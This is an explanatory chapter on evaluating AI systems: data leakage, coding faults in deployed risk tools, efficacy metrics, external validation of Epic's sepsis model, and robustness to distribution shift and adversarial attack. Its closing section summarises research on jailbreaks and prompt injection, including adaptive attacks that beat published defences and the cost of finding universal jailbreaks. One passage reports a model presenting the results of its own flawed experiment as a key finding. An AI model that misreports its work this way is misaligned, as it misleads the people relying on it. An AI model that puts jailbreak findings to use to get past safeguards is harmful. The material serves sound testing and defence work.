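Shuffling the labels tests for one form of data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship is absent in real use, so measured performance is usually too high. They distinguish eight types, which could arise at the benefits office as follows.

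| Type of leakage | How it could happen at the benefits office | How a tester could look for it |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The office scores the model on the applications it learned from | Trace which records each reported figure comes from |
| Joint pre-processing | The office fills in missing incomes with an average that includes the test applications | Split the data first, rerun the pipeline and compare |
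| Joint selection of fields | The office picks the fields that best predict errors in all applications, then splits the data | Shuffle the labels and rerun the pipeline |
| Duplicates | The same application is in both sets | Search for matching and near-matching records |
| Illegitimate fields | One field holds the date of a correction letter, which exists only after an officer has found an error | Ask when staff fill in each field, and remove suspiciously strong ones |
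| Leakage over time | The model trains on this year's applications and the test uses last year's | Compare the dates in the two sets |
| Related cases | Two applications from one household are on opposite sides of the split | Keep households together and measure again |
| Unrepresentative test set | The office leaves out cases on which its officers disagreed | Compare the test set with incoming applications |

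Whether a model can legitimately use a field depends on the task, and a tester may need an expert to decide. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. They also count a badly chosen test set as leakage because it inflates performance in the same way, though earlier writers generally did not. In one autism study, for example, researchers excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

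Duplicates are the easiest type to put into numbers. The benefits model finds 120 of the 200 errors in the test set, so its recall, the share of errors that it finds, is 60 per cent. Now suppose that a tenth of the error cases were also in the training data, and that the model has memorised them perfectly:

- 20 memorised errors, all found = 20
- 180 unseen errors, 60% found = 108
- Measured recall = (20 + 108) ÷ 200 = 64%

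The tester can find the true recall by removing the 20 duplicates, which leaves 108 ÷ 180 = 60 per cent. More generally, if d is the leaked share of error cases and r is the true recall, measured recall is d + (1 − d) × r. Leakage therefore inflates recall by d × (1 − r), which is larger for a weak model than for a strong one. A model with a true recall of 30 per cent would score 37 per cent in the same test.

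A difference of four points can change which model an office buys. The office would choose this model over a rival that finds 62 per cent of unseen errors and memorises nothing, although the rival would do better in use.

Something similar happened in research on predicting civil wars. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 studies that had tested their predictions on separate data and published complete code and data. They read the code, corrected the errors they found and reran the affected analyses. Four studies had leakage, and they were the only four to report that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After correction, the complex models were no better in three of the studies. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Leakage affected the simpler models as well, but the complex ones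 picked up the spurious patterns more easily.

Kapoor and Narayanan also surveyed reviews of machine learning in other sciences and found 22, from 17 fields, that reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024, their running list on the Princeton University web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. In law, reviewers found problems in 156 of the 171 papers they examined.

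These totals depend on which fields researchers chose to review, so they do not give a rate for science as a whole. They also depend on judgement. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), an earlier version of the survey, listed all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, while the 2024 version lists 16. Kapoor and Narayanan still consider their total a lower bound, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. None of the errors in the civil war studies was visible in the papers' text.

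To prevent leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions, on which researchers must justify, for example, why each field is legitimate. They tried it on the four civil war studies and concluded that it would have exposed the leakage in all of them. However, readers cannot verify the answers without the code and data. An organisation building a product can also use the model on a small scale first. If the benefits model found 64 per cent of errors in the test but a clearly lower share in a month of new applications that officers checked in full, leakage or a change in the applications could explain the drop.

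### Coding faults in deployed systems

Inspectors in the Netherlands found faults in a risk tool that probation officers had used for seven years. The tool, OXREC, estimates from thirteen characteristics how likely a person is to reoffend. Officers use it in more than 43,500 reports a year, which go mostly to prosecutors and courts. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), identified three faults from the source code, its version history and the design documents:

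- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there at all. Because of the swapped formulas, these people got the right formula anyway.
- The weight for drug problems in the formula for general reoffending was 0.512, although the published value is 0.571.

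A programmer who noticed and repaired only the swap would have given short-term prisoners the wrong formula.

To measure the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one with the service's implementation and with the correct one. The risk category for general reoffending was wrong for 21 per cent of combinations, and in about two-thirds of these cases it was too low. The category for violent reoffending was wrong for 6 per cent.

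The Inspectorate treats these percentages as estimates of the share of cases affected, which is doubtful because each combination counts once, however few people it describes. The comparison also combines the effect of programming mistakes with that of a deliberate decision to leave out two of the original tool's characteristics, migration background and severe mental illness. The inspectors did not examine how the wrong scores affected officers' advice or judges' decisions.

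OXREC's developers validated it on data about 15,401 people in the Netherlands before the service adopted it. That study assessed the formula, so it could not show whether the service's own software would apply it correctly. Checking the software against a few cases worked out by hand from the published formula would probably have exposed the swap.

A calculation of this kind exposed a fault in Arkansas. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began to use an algorithm instead of nurses' discretion to set hours of home care for elderly and disabled people. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, bed-ridden and had advanced dementia, went from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that when her case came to trial that October, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who had invented the algorithm, found that the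 state's software had placed her in too mild a category. Legal Aid's guide for claimants, *ARChoices*, adds that the nurses who assessed people did not know how the algorithm worked.

Legal Aid represented Jacobs, so its account comes from one side of the case. The judgment, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, does not mention the fault. Jacobs won because the state had given inadequate notice of the change, but she lost her claim about the lack of clear standards. However, The Markup (2020), a news organisation, also reported that the lawsuit had revealed errors in how the software vendor accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The diabetes problem may have been more a questionable choice of version than a coding mistake, since New York used the same version of the algorithm.

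### Behaviour that is not in the code

The inspectors could find the wrong weight in OXREC because the tool has a short formula and its developers had published the correct values. A large neural network may have billions of parameters, and nobody has a list of their correct values. The program that runs such a network mostly multiplies and adds, and how it treats a particular application depends on the parameters learned in training.

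If the benefits office trained two models with the same code on records from different districts, the models might flag quite different people, even though their source code would be identical. A reviewer can tell from the training code what objective the developers chose and whether they split the data before processing it, but not whether the labels were right or what the model learned from them. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise lists the difficulty of seeing a system's effects among the main limits of code audits.

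## Efficacy: does the system do its job?

Efficacy is how well a system does its intended job in its real setting, on cases it has not seen. Clean data and correct code do not guarantee it, because the inputs may predict the outcome poorly. For example, an applicant may misremember their income and still submit a form that looks ordinary.

Testers usually start with performance on a test set. A high score is evidence of efficacy, but data leakage may have inflated it, and later cases may differ from those in the test set. Efficacy also differs from usefulness, which depends on what would happen without the system and on what people do with its outputs. The benefits office's model finds 120 errors by sending 300 applications to officers. A random selection of 300 would contain about 30 errors, so the model's flags are informative. But if a simple rule, such as checking everyone with more than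 one employer, found 115, the model might not be worth its cost.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and false positive rate

Testers can calculate four common metrics from the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

| Metric | What it measures | Formula | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases the model gets right | (TP + TN) ÷ all cases | (120 + 1,620) ÷ 2,000 = 87% |
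| Precision | Share of flags that are right | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 120 ÷ 300 = 40% |
| Recall | Share of errors that the model finds | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | Share of error-free cases that the model flags | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 180 ÷ 1,800 = 10% |

Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". Their "specificity" is 100 per cent minus the false positive rate.

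The model's accuracy of 87 per cent is lower than the 90 per cent that a model would score by never flagging anyone, because it would be right about all 1,800 error-free applications. Accuracy is misleading here because errors are rare and a missed error lowers the score no more than an unnecessary check does. Piorkowski and colleagues want a risk metric to rise whenever the model improves in the respect the metric is meant to measure. Accuracy fails this requirement at the benefits office, where replacing a model that finds no errors with one that finds 120 lowers the score by three percentage points.

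None of the other three metrics is enough on its own either. A model would have a recall of 100 per cent if it flagged everybody and a false positive rate of zero if it flagged nobody.

Most models output a probability, and the office chooses the threshold above which the model flags an application. Suppose the office lowers the threshold, and the model now flags 500 applications and finds 150 errors. Recall rises from 60 to 75 per cent, but precision falls to 30 per cent and the false positive rate rises to 19 per cent.

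Precision also depends on how common errors are. If only 5 per cent of applications contained an error, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the model would find 60 of 100 errors and wrongly flag 190 of 1,900 error-free applications. Precision would fall from 40 to 24 per cent (60 ÷ 250). A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a buyer whose cases contain errors at a different rate.

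### The area under the ROC curve

To compare models without choosing a threshold, testers often use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guesswork. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with an error than to a randomly chosen case without one:

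AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

For example, suppose two applications with errors score 0.8 and 0.3, and three without errors score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an application with errors with one without. The application scoring 0.8 ranks above all three error-free ones, and the one scoring 0.3 ranks above two, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

The benefits office's four counts give only one point on the curve, with a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a recall of 60 per cent. The model's AUC could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96, depending on how it ranks the applications on each side of the threshold. A tester needs the model's scores to calculate the AUC.

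AUC does not depend on how common the outcome is, so when the outcome is rare, a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. AUC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all applicants.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among applications to which it gives a 30 per cent chance of an error, about 30 per cent should contain one. Testers sort the cases into groups by predicted probability, then compare the average prediction in each group with the share of cases that turned out positive. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

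expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of cases × gap between average prediction and observed share)

Suppose the model gives its 300 flagged applications an average error probability of 60 per cent, but only 40 per cent contain an error. It gives the other 1,700 an average of 5 per cent, and 4.7 per cent (80 ÷ 1,700) contain an error. The calibration error is 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 0.3, or about 3.3 percentage points. This looks small because most applications are in the group with the 0.3-point gap, so testers should also check each group separately.

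The 20-point gap affects decisions. If a manual check costs 40 euros and catching an error saves 100 euros on average, a check is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 40 per cent. Based on the model's probabilities, the office would expect the 300 checks to cost 12,000 euros and save 18,000. The checks would actually save 12,000 euros, so the office would only break even.

Calibration and AUC measure different things. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged, because the applications would stay in the same order, but would make a well-calibrated model underestimate the chance of an error. A model that gave every application a 10 per cent chance of an error would be perfectly calibrated on this test set but would not help in choosing which ones to check.

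### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

Even a careful developer cannot test a model on everyone it will be used to assess. Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model may perform badly on an applicant quite unlike those in its training data. External validation reduces uncertainty about how a model will perform on new cases by testing it on cases from a different place or organisation, preferably with testers who did not build it.

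A well-known case is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal without early treatment. Epic, which makes software for patient records, released the model in 2018. It estimates each patient's risk from the record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

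The results were more worrying at a threshold within Epic's recommended range. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients at this setting but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. In every 1,000 stays, about 180 patients would have alerts, but only about 23 of them would have sepsis, a precision of about one in eight. Another 47 would have sepsis and no alert. Clinicians had already recognised most of the cases that the model found. Alerts are most useful for patients whose sepsis clinicians have missed, but only 7 per cent of the sepsis patients were both missed by clinicians and flagged by the model.

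The two sets of figures differed partly because their labels used different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but argues that a definition based on billing codes is imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body, describes Epic's definition slightly differently, as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. Wong, Otles and colleagues used criteria from US public health and Medicare authorities.

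The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by relying on those prescriptions and still give doctors no warning.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations of Epic's sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model could therefore perform as well as Epic reported in some places, but a hospital could not know whether it was one of them without testing the model.

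Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. The first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, whereas the second trains on local records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold separately at each site so that the model found 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

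| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% recall (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were fairly accurate. The new version also beat the old one at every site. But between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients it flagged, depending on the site, did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, mainly because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. The thresholds do not transfer between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have found fewer than 60 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

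The result also depends on how testers count. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, so a tester can check whether a patient's score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began, or whether each score was a good prediction. At Emory the AUC was 0.90 when the researchers counted by visit, and 0.76 when they counted every score and checked whether sepsis followed at any time during the stay. Counting by score gives a better idea of the alerts that staff would face. Depending on the site, they would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours.

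The recall figures are somewhat inflated because, on Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour and had no blood count yet, for whom the model's scores are unreliable. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers recall from 60 to about 42 per cent. The alerts may also have affected the labels, because a doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. However, sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so this effect was probably small.

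According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether either version saved lives. All the hospitals in their study had switched to the new model, so it had no comparable group of patients whose doctors worked without alerts.

### What a field trial adds

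A randomised field trial creates such a comparison group. Researchers randomly assign cases to be handled with or without the system, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. They then compare outcomes.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) report a trial of this kind in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. About 106,000 Swedish women were screened for breast cancer, either with the usual two radiologists reading each set of X-rays or with AI support. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer, sent most X-rays to one radiologist and those with the highest estimated risk to two, and marked suspicious areas.

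Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support cut their reading workload by 44 per cent, the medical news site ecancer reported in January 2026. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that radiologists overlooked, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but chance could explain this difference. The result still met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was no worse on this measure. The higher detection rate is less conclusive evidence of a health benefit, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

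A test on old X-rays could have measured how well the software ranks them, but not whether radiologists would follow bad advice or overrule good advice, or whether cancers would be missed with one reader instead of two. The trial measured the combined effect of the software, the people and the new routine. It also had to run long enough for cancers to appear between screenings. Its result applies to that software in Swedish screening, so a hospital that buys a different product still needs its own evidence.

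The benefits office could run a smaller trial by randomly dividing 4,000 new applications into two equal groups, each with about 200 errors. In one group, officers use their experience to choose 300 applications to check, and correct 70 errors. In the other, the model flags 300 applications that include 120 errors, but officers dismiss some flags too quickly and correct only 90. A full check of both groups afterwards would show that the model's recall was still 60 per cent, as in the original test, but that using it led to only 20 more corrections, a much smaller gain than the recall figure suggests.

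### Benchmark scores and real work

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have no single job that a test set could represent. Developers instead report scores on benchmarks, some of which now imitate office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built one such benchmark, GDPval, from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. They reported that the best models' work was approaching the quality of industry experts' work.

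Such tasks are still more clearly defined than most jobs. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a GDPval task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a possible client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. An employee might first have to find the right price list and work out what the client really needs.

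*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives further reasons why scores and real work diverge. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for these benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own work. One of its researchers had already tried this with three tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and the models failed all three (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*).

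The larger test had 11 tasks, including graphic design, research planning and short research reports. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders then checked what share of the requirements for human staff each piece of work met.

In October 2026, the two best of the six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 per cent. Some of their failures were serious. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

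A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. An organisation using only the index to choose between them would have no reason to expect a 17-point difference. None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

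A model can average 82 per cent and still fail every task because the score counts requirements. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time (0.82 to the power of 10). The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports a similar pattern on 91 other tasks, of which the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3 per cent. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources, and these errors are harder for a busy reader to catch.

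Epoch AI's test covers few tasks at one research organisation, so a law firm or a benefits office might get quite different results. Its standard is also strict, since a draft that meets 82 per cent of the requirements may save an employee time even after corrections. The averages also exclude basic chart-making, which Epoch AI removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

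## Robustness: does performance hold when conditions change?

Robustness is how well a system's performance holds when its inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. A test-set score measures performance on one collection of cases from one period. Later, more people may apply to the benefits office on paper, its scanner may begin to misread figures, or applicants may learn which answers get an application flagged. Each of these changes needs its own test.

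| Change | Example at the benefits office | Test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution shift | More people apply on paper | Compare results across sites, periods or segments | Performance in each one |
| Random corruption | The scanner misreads digits | Damage the inputs at random, in steps | Accuracy at each level of damage |
| Deliberate attack | An applicant rewords answers to avoid a flag | Search for the most harmful change within a limit | Worst-case accuracy within that limit |

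A good result in one row is weak evidence of good results in the others. For example, a model may withstand random damage but fail under attack, because random damage rarely produces the specific change an attacker would look for.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. To look for its effects, testers report results separately for different parts of the data instead of giving one average. Piorkowski and colleagues mention techniques that search for segments of the data where accuracy is unusually low, and others that generate difficult artificial cases.

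Suppose 400 of the office's 2,000 test applications came on paper and 1,600 online, with errors in 10 per cent of each. The model finds 120 of the 200 errors overall:

- Online: 108 of 160 errors found = 67.5% recall
- Paper: 12 of 40 errors found = 30% recall

If the share of paper applications doubled to 40 per cent, overall recall would fall from 60 to 52.5 per cent (0.6 × 67.5 + 0.4 × 30), even though the model's recall on each type of application would not change. The 30 per cent recall for paper applications is a rough estimate because it is based on only 40 errors, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent.

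To test for change over time, the office can train a model on older applications and measure its performance separately on each later month. A steady decline suggests that the model will keep getting worse after launch. Comparing performance across sites works the same way. Hospitals discovered through such a comparison that a threshold for Epic's sepsis model did not transfer from one hospital to another.

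The outcome can also become rarer or more common. If a clearer form halved the share of faulty applications from 10 to 5 per cent, precision would fall from 40 to 24 per cent, as in the efficacy example, even with recall and the false positive rate unchanged. Officers would find that about three out of four flags were wrong and might conclude that the model had broken, when the applications had improved.

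Concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome, is harder to notice. If a new law counted child maintenance as income, an application that was correct last year would now contain an error, even though every field was the same. Comparing old segments or periods could not have predicted this, because those tests cover only conditions for which the office already has labelled cases.

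### Random corruption

In a corruption test, the tester damages the inputs at random and measures performance at each level of damage. For images, testers add noise, blur or compression. At the benefits office, testers could simulate a bad scanner by changing random digits in the copy that the model receives. The officers' labels remain valid because the original applications have not changed.

| Digits misread | Errors found (of 200) | Wrongly flagged (of 1,800) | Accuracy |
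|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 180 | 87% |
| 1% | 116 | 198 | 86% |
| 5% | 104 | 270 | 82% |
| 10% | 96 | 396 | 75% |

Testers often average accuracy across the damaged rows, which gives 81 per cent here, but this hides how much the officers' work changes. At the highest level of damage, they would check 492 applications to find 96 errors, a precision of 20 per cent. Accuracy can also mislead, as in the efficacy tests, because a model that never flags anyone would stay 90 per cent accurate however bad the scanner became.

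The damage levels tested should be realistic. If the office's scanner misreads about one digit in a hundred, the 1 per cent row is the relevant one, and the model performs well at that level. Because the damage is random, testers should also repeat the test several times and report how much the results vary.

### Worst-case accuracy within a budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. Any model will fail if the alteration is large enough, so testers first set a perturbation budget, written ε, which limits the size of the change. For images, the budget often limits how much each pixel's brightness can change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, testers commonly allow changes of up to 8 steps for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, and people can hardly see changes this small. For the benefits form, the budget could be the number of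 answers that an applicant may reword without changing the facts.

Robust accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right under every change within the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it in terms of the smallest change that would fool the model:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1[dᵢ > ε]

N is the number of test cases, and dᵢ is the size of the smallest change that makes the model wrong about case i. If the model already gets case i wrong, dᵢ is 0. The term 1[dᵢ > ε] equals 1 if dᵢ exceeds the budget ε and 0 otherwise. If five cases have dᵢ values of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6, ordinary accuracy is 80 per cent, and robust accuracy is 60 per cent for a budget of 1 and 40 per cent for a budget of 3.

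Which model looks best can depend on the budget, the largest change an attacker is allowed to make. One model may withstand small changes but fail abruptly at larger ones, while another declines slowly. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget for ten ImageNet models, each moved at least two places in the ranking. They therefore recommend reporting robust accuracy as a curve over many budgets. Results can also depend on the kind of change, since a model that withstands faint changes across a whole picture may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

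### Upper and lower bounds

Testers can rarely calculate dᵢ exactly, so they run an attack, a program that searches for a change that fools the model. If the attack finds one within the budget, the case is not robust. If it finds none, there may be no such change, or the attack may have missed it. The test counts the case as robust either way, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

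Testing a model with stronger attacks lowers the upper bound on its robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists eleven ImageNet models that scored between 2.3 and 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, than under a simpler attack with the same budget. One model's score fell from 48.4 to 42.4 per cent.

In certification, the tester proves mathematically that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer on a given case. Cases without a proof may still be robust, so the certified share is a lower bound on the share of robust cases.

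Suppose the benefits model gets 1,740 of the 2,000 test applications right. An attack that rewords up to two answers overturns 340 of these, and a certification method covers 1,000:

- Upper bound from the attack: 1,400 ÷ 2,000 = 70%
- Lower bound from certification: 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50%

True robust accuracy is somewhere between the two, and nobody knows the status of the 400 applications in the gap. An applicant is unlikely to try to get flagged, so the office might prefer to run the same calculation on only the 120 correctly flagged applications.

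One certification method is randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* (2026) credits to Cohen and colleagues. The tester makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most frequent answer as the result. A slightly altered input produces nearly the same cloud of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only a little. If the majority is large enough, no small change can overturn it. The guaranteed distance is:

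certified distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p, which must exceed one half, is a cautious estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, the certified distance is 0.64 for a 90 per cent majority and 1.16 for a 99 per cent majority.

The guarantee applies to the voting procedure, so a model certified this way has no guarantee if the organisation runs it without the noise. The guarantee also covers only changes up to the stated size, measured as overall distance, and it holds with high probability, not certainty, because the tester estimates p from a sample. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that attackers have also fooled systems with certified defences. If the proof is correct, a successful attack must use a change that the proof doesn't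 cover.

### Published defences that failed stronger tests

Testing a model against known attacks gives only an upper bound on its robustness, and many researchers have reported bounds that proved too high. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences for image models that a leading conference had just accepted. All nine had been reported as highly robust against attackers with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partly, while keeping to the attack budgets used in the original papers. For several defences, accuracy under attack fell to zero.

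Most attacks on image models follow the gradient, a calculation of how the model's error changes when each pixel changes slightly. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, often unintentionally, so the attacks failed to find harmful changes that still existed.

Athalye and colleagues describe warning signs that testers can check for. An attack that may change an image without limit should succeed every time, because it could replace the image altogether. If it does not, the attack is faulty. Random guessing should not find failures that a gradient-based search has missed, and an attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs. Adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers, was a defence that held up. It kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

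Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which a tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more published defences whose authors had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly automated the design of adaptive attacks. It tried the method on 24 defences and, for ten of them, found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

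Developing a defence is harder than breaking one, because a critic needs only one attack that works. Developers who test their own defence may also stop searching for such an attack too soon, because they want their attacks to fail. An organisation that buys a supposedly robust model therefore has good reason to ask who attacked it, whether the attackers knew how the defence worked, and how long they tried.

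Image models remain far from robust even to changes that people barely notice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model got 93.6 per cent of ordinary images right and 75.28 per cent under attack. Thirty ImageNet models trained for robustness averaged 46.69 per cent under attack. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may do better. All the figures under attack are upper bounds, so these models' true accuracy could be lower.

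### Attacks on language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to help with something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Developers have often tested defences against both with a fixed list of known attacks, repeating a mistake made in early tests of image models.

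*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. For two defences against prompt injection, the success rate was as low as 1 per cent with a fixed set of attacks and above 95 per cent with an adaptive search. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who broke the defences in every scenario. Skilled people found better attacks on language models than programs did in this study, although programs usually find better attacks on image models. The results for the twelve defences are not comparable with each other because the study tested each defence in its original set-up.

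Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness, so testers increasingly measure how much effort an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. In July 2026, the testers needed $58 to find one that worked across every area for Grok 4.5, and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker using their method would have to spend more than $14,000, though a better method could cost less. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

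The best safeguards have improved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, and experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break the second. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it had tested up to October 2025. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, reports that general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to misuse.

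Another metric is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put it at 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. Even when this chance is low, attackers can improve their odds by trying again. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 50 would be 51 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may notice and block someone who keeps trying.

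Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests both whether a model's refusals hold under attack and whether it still answers harmless questions. This avoids rewarding a model that resists every jailbreak by refusing every request.

### Rewording and repetition

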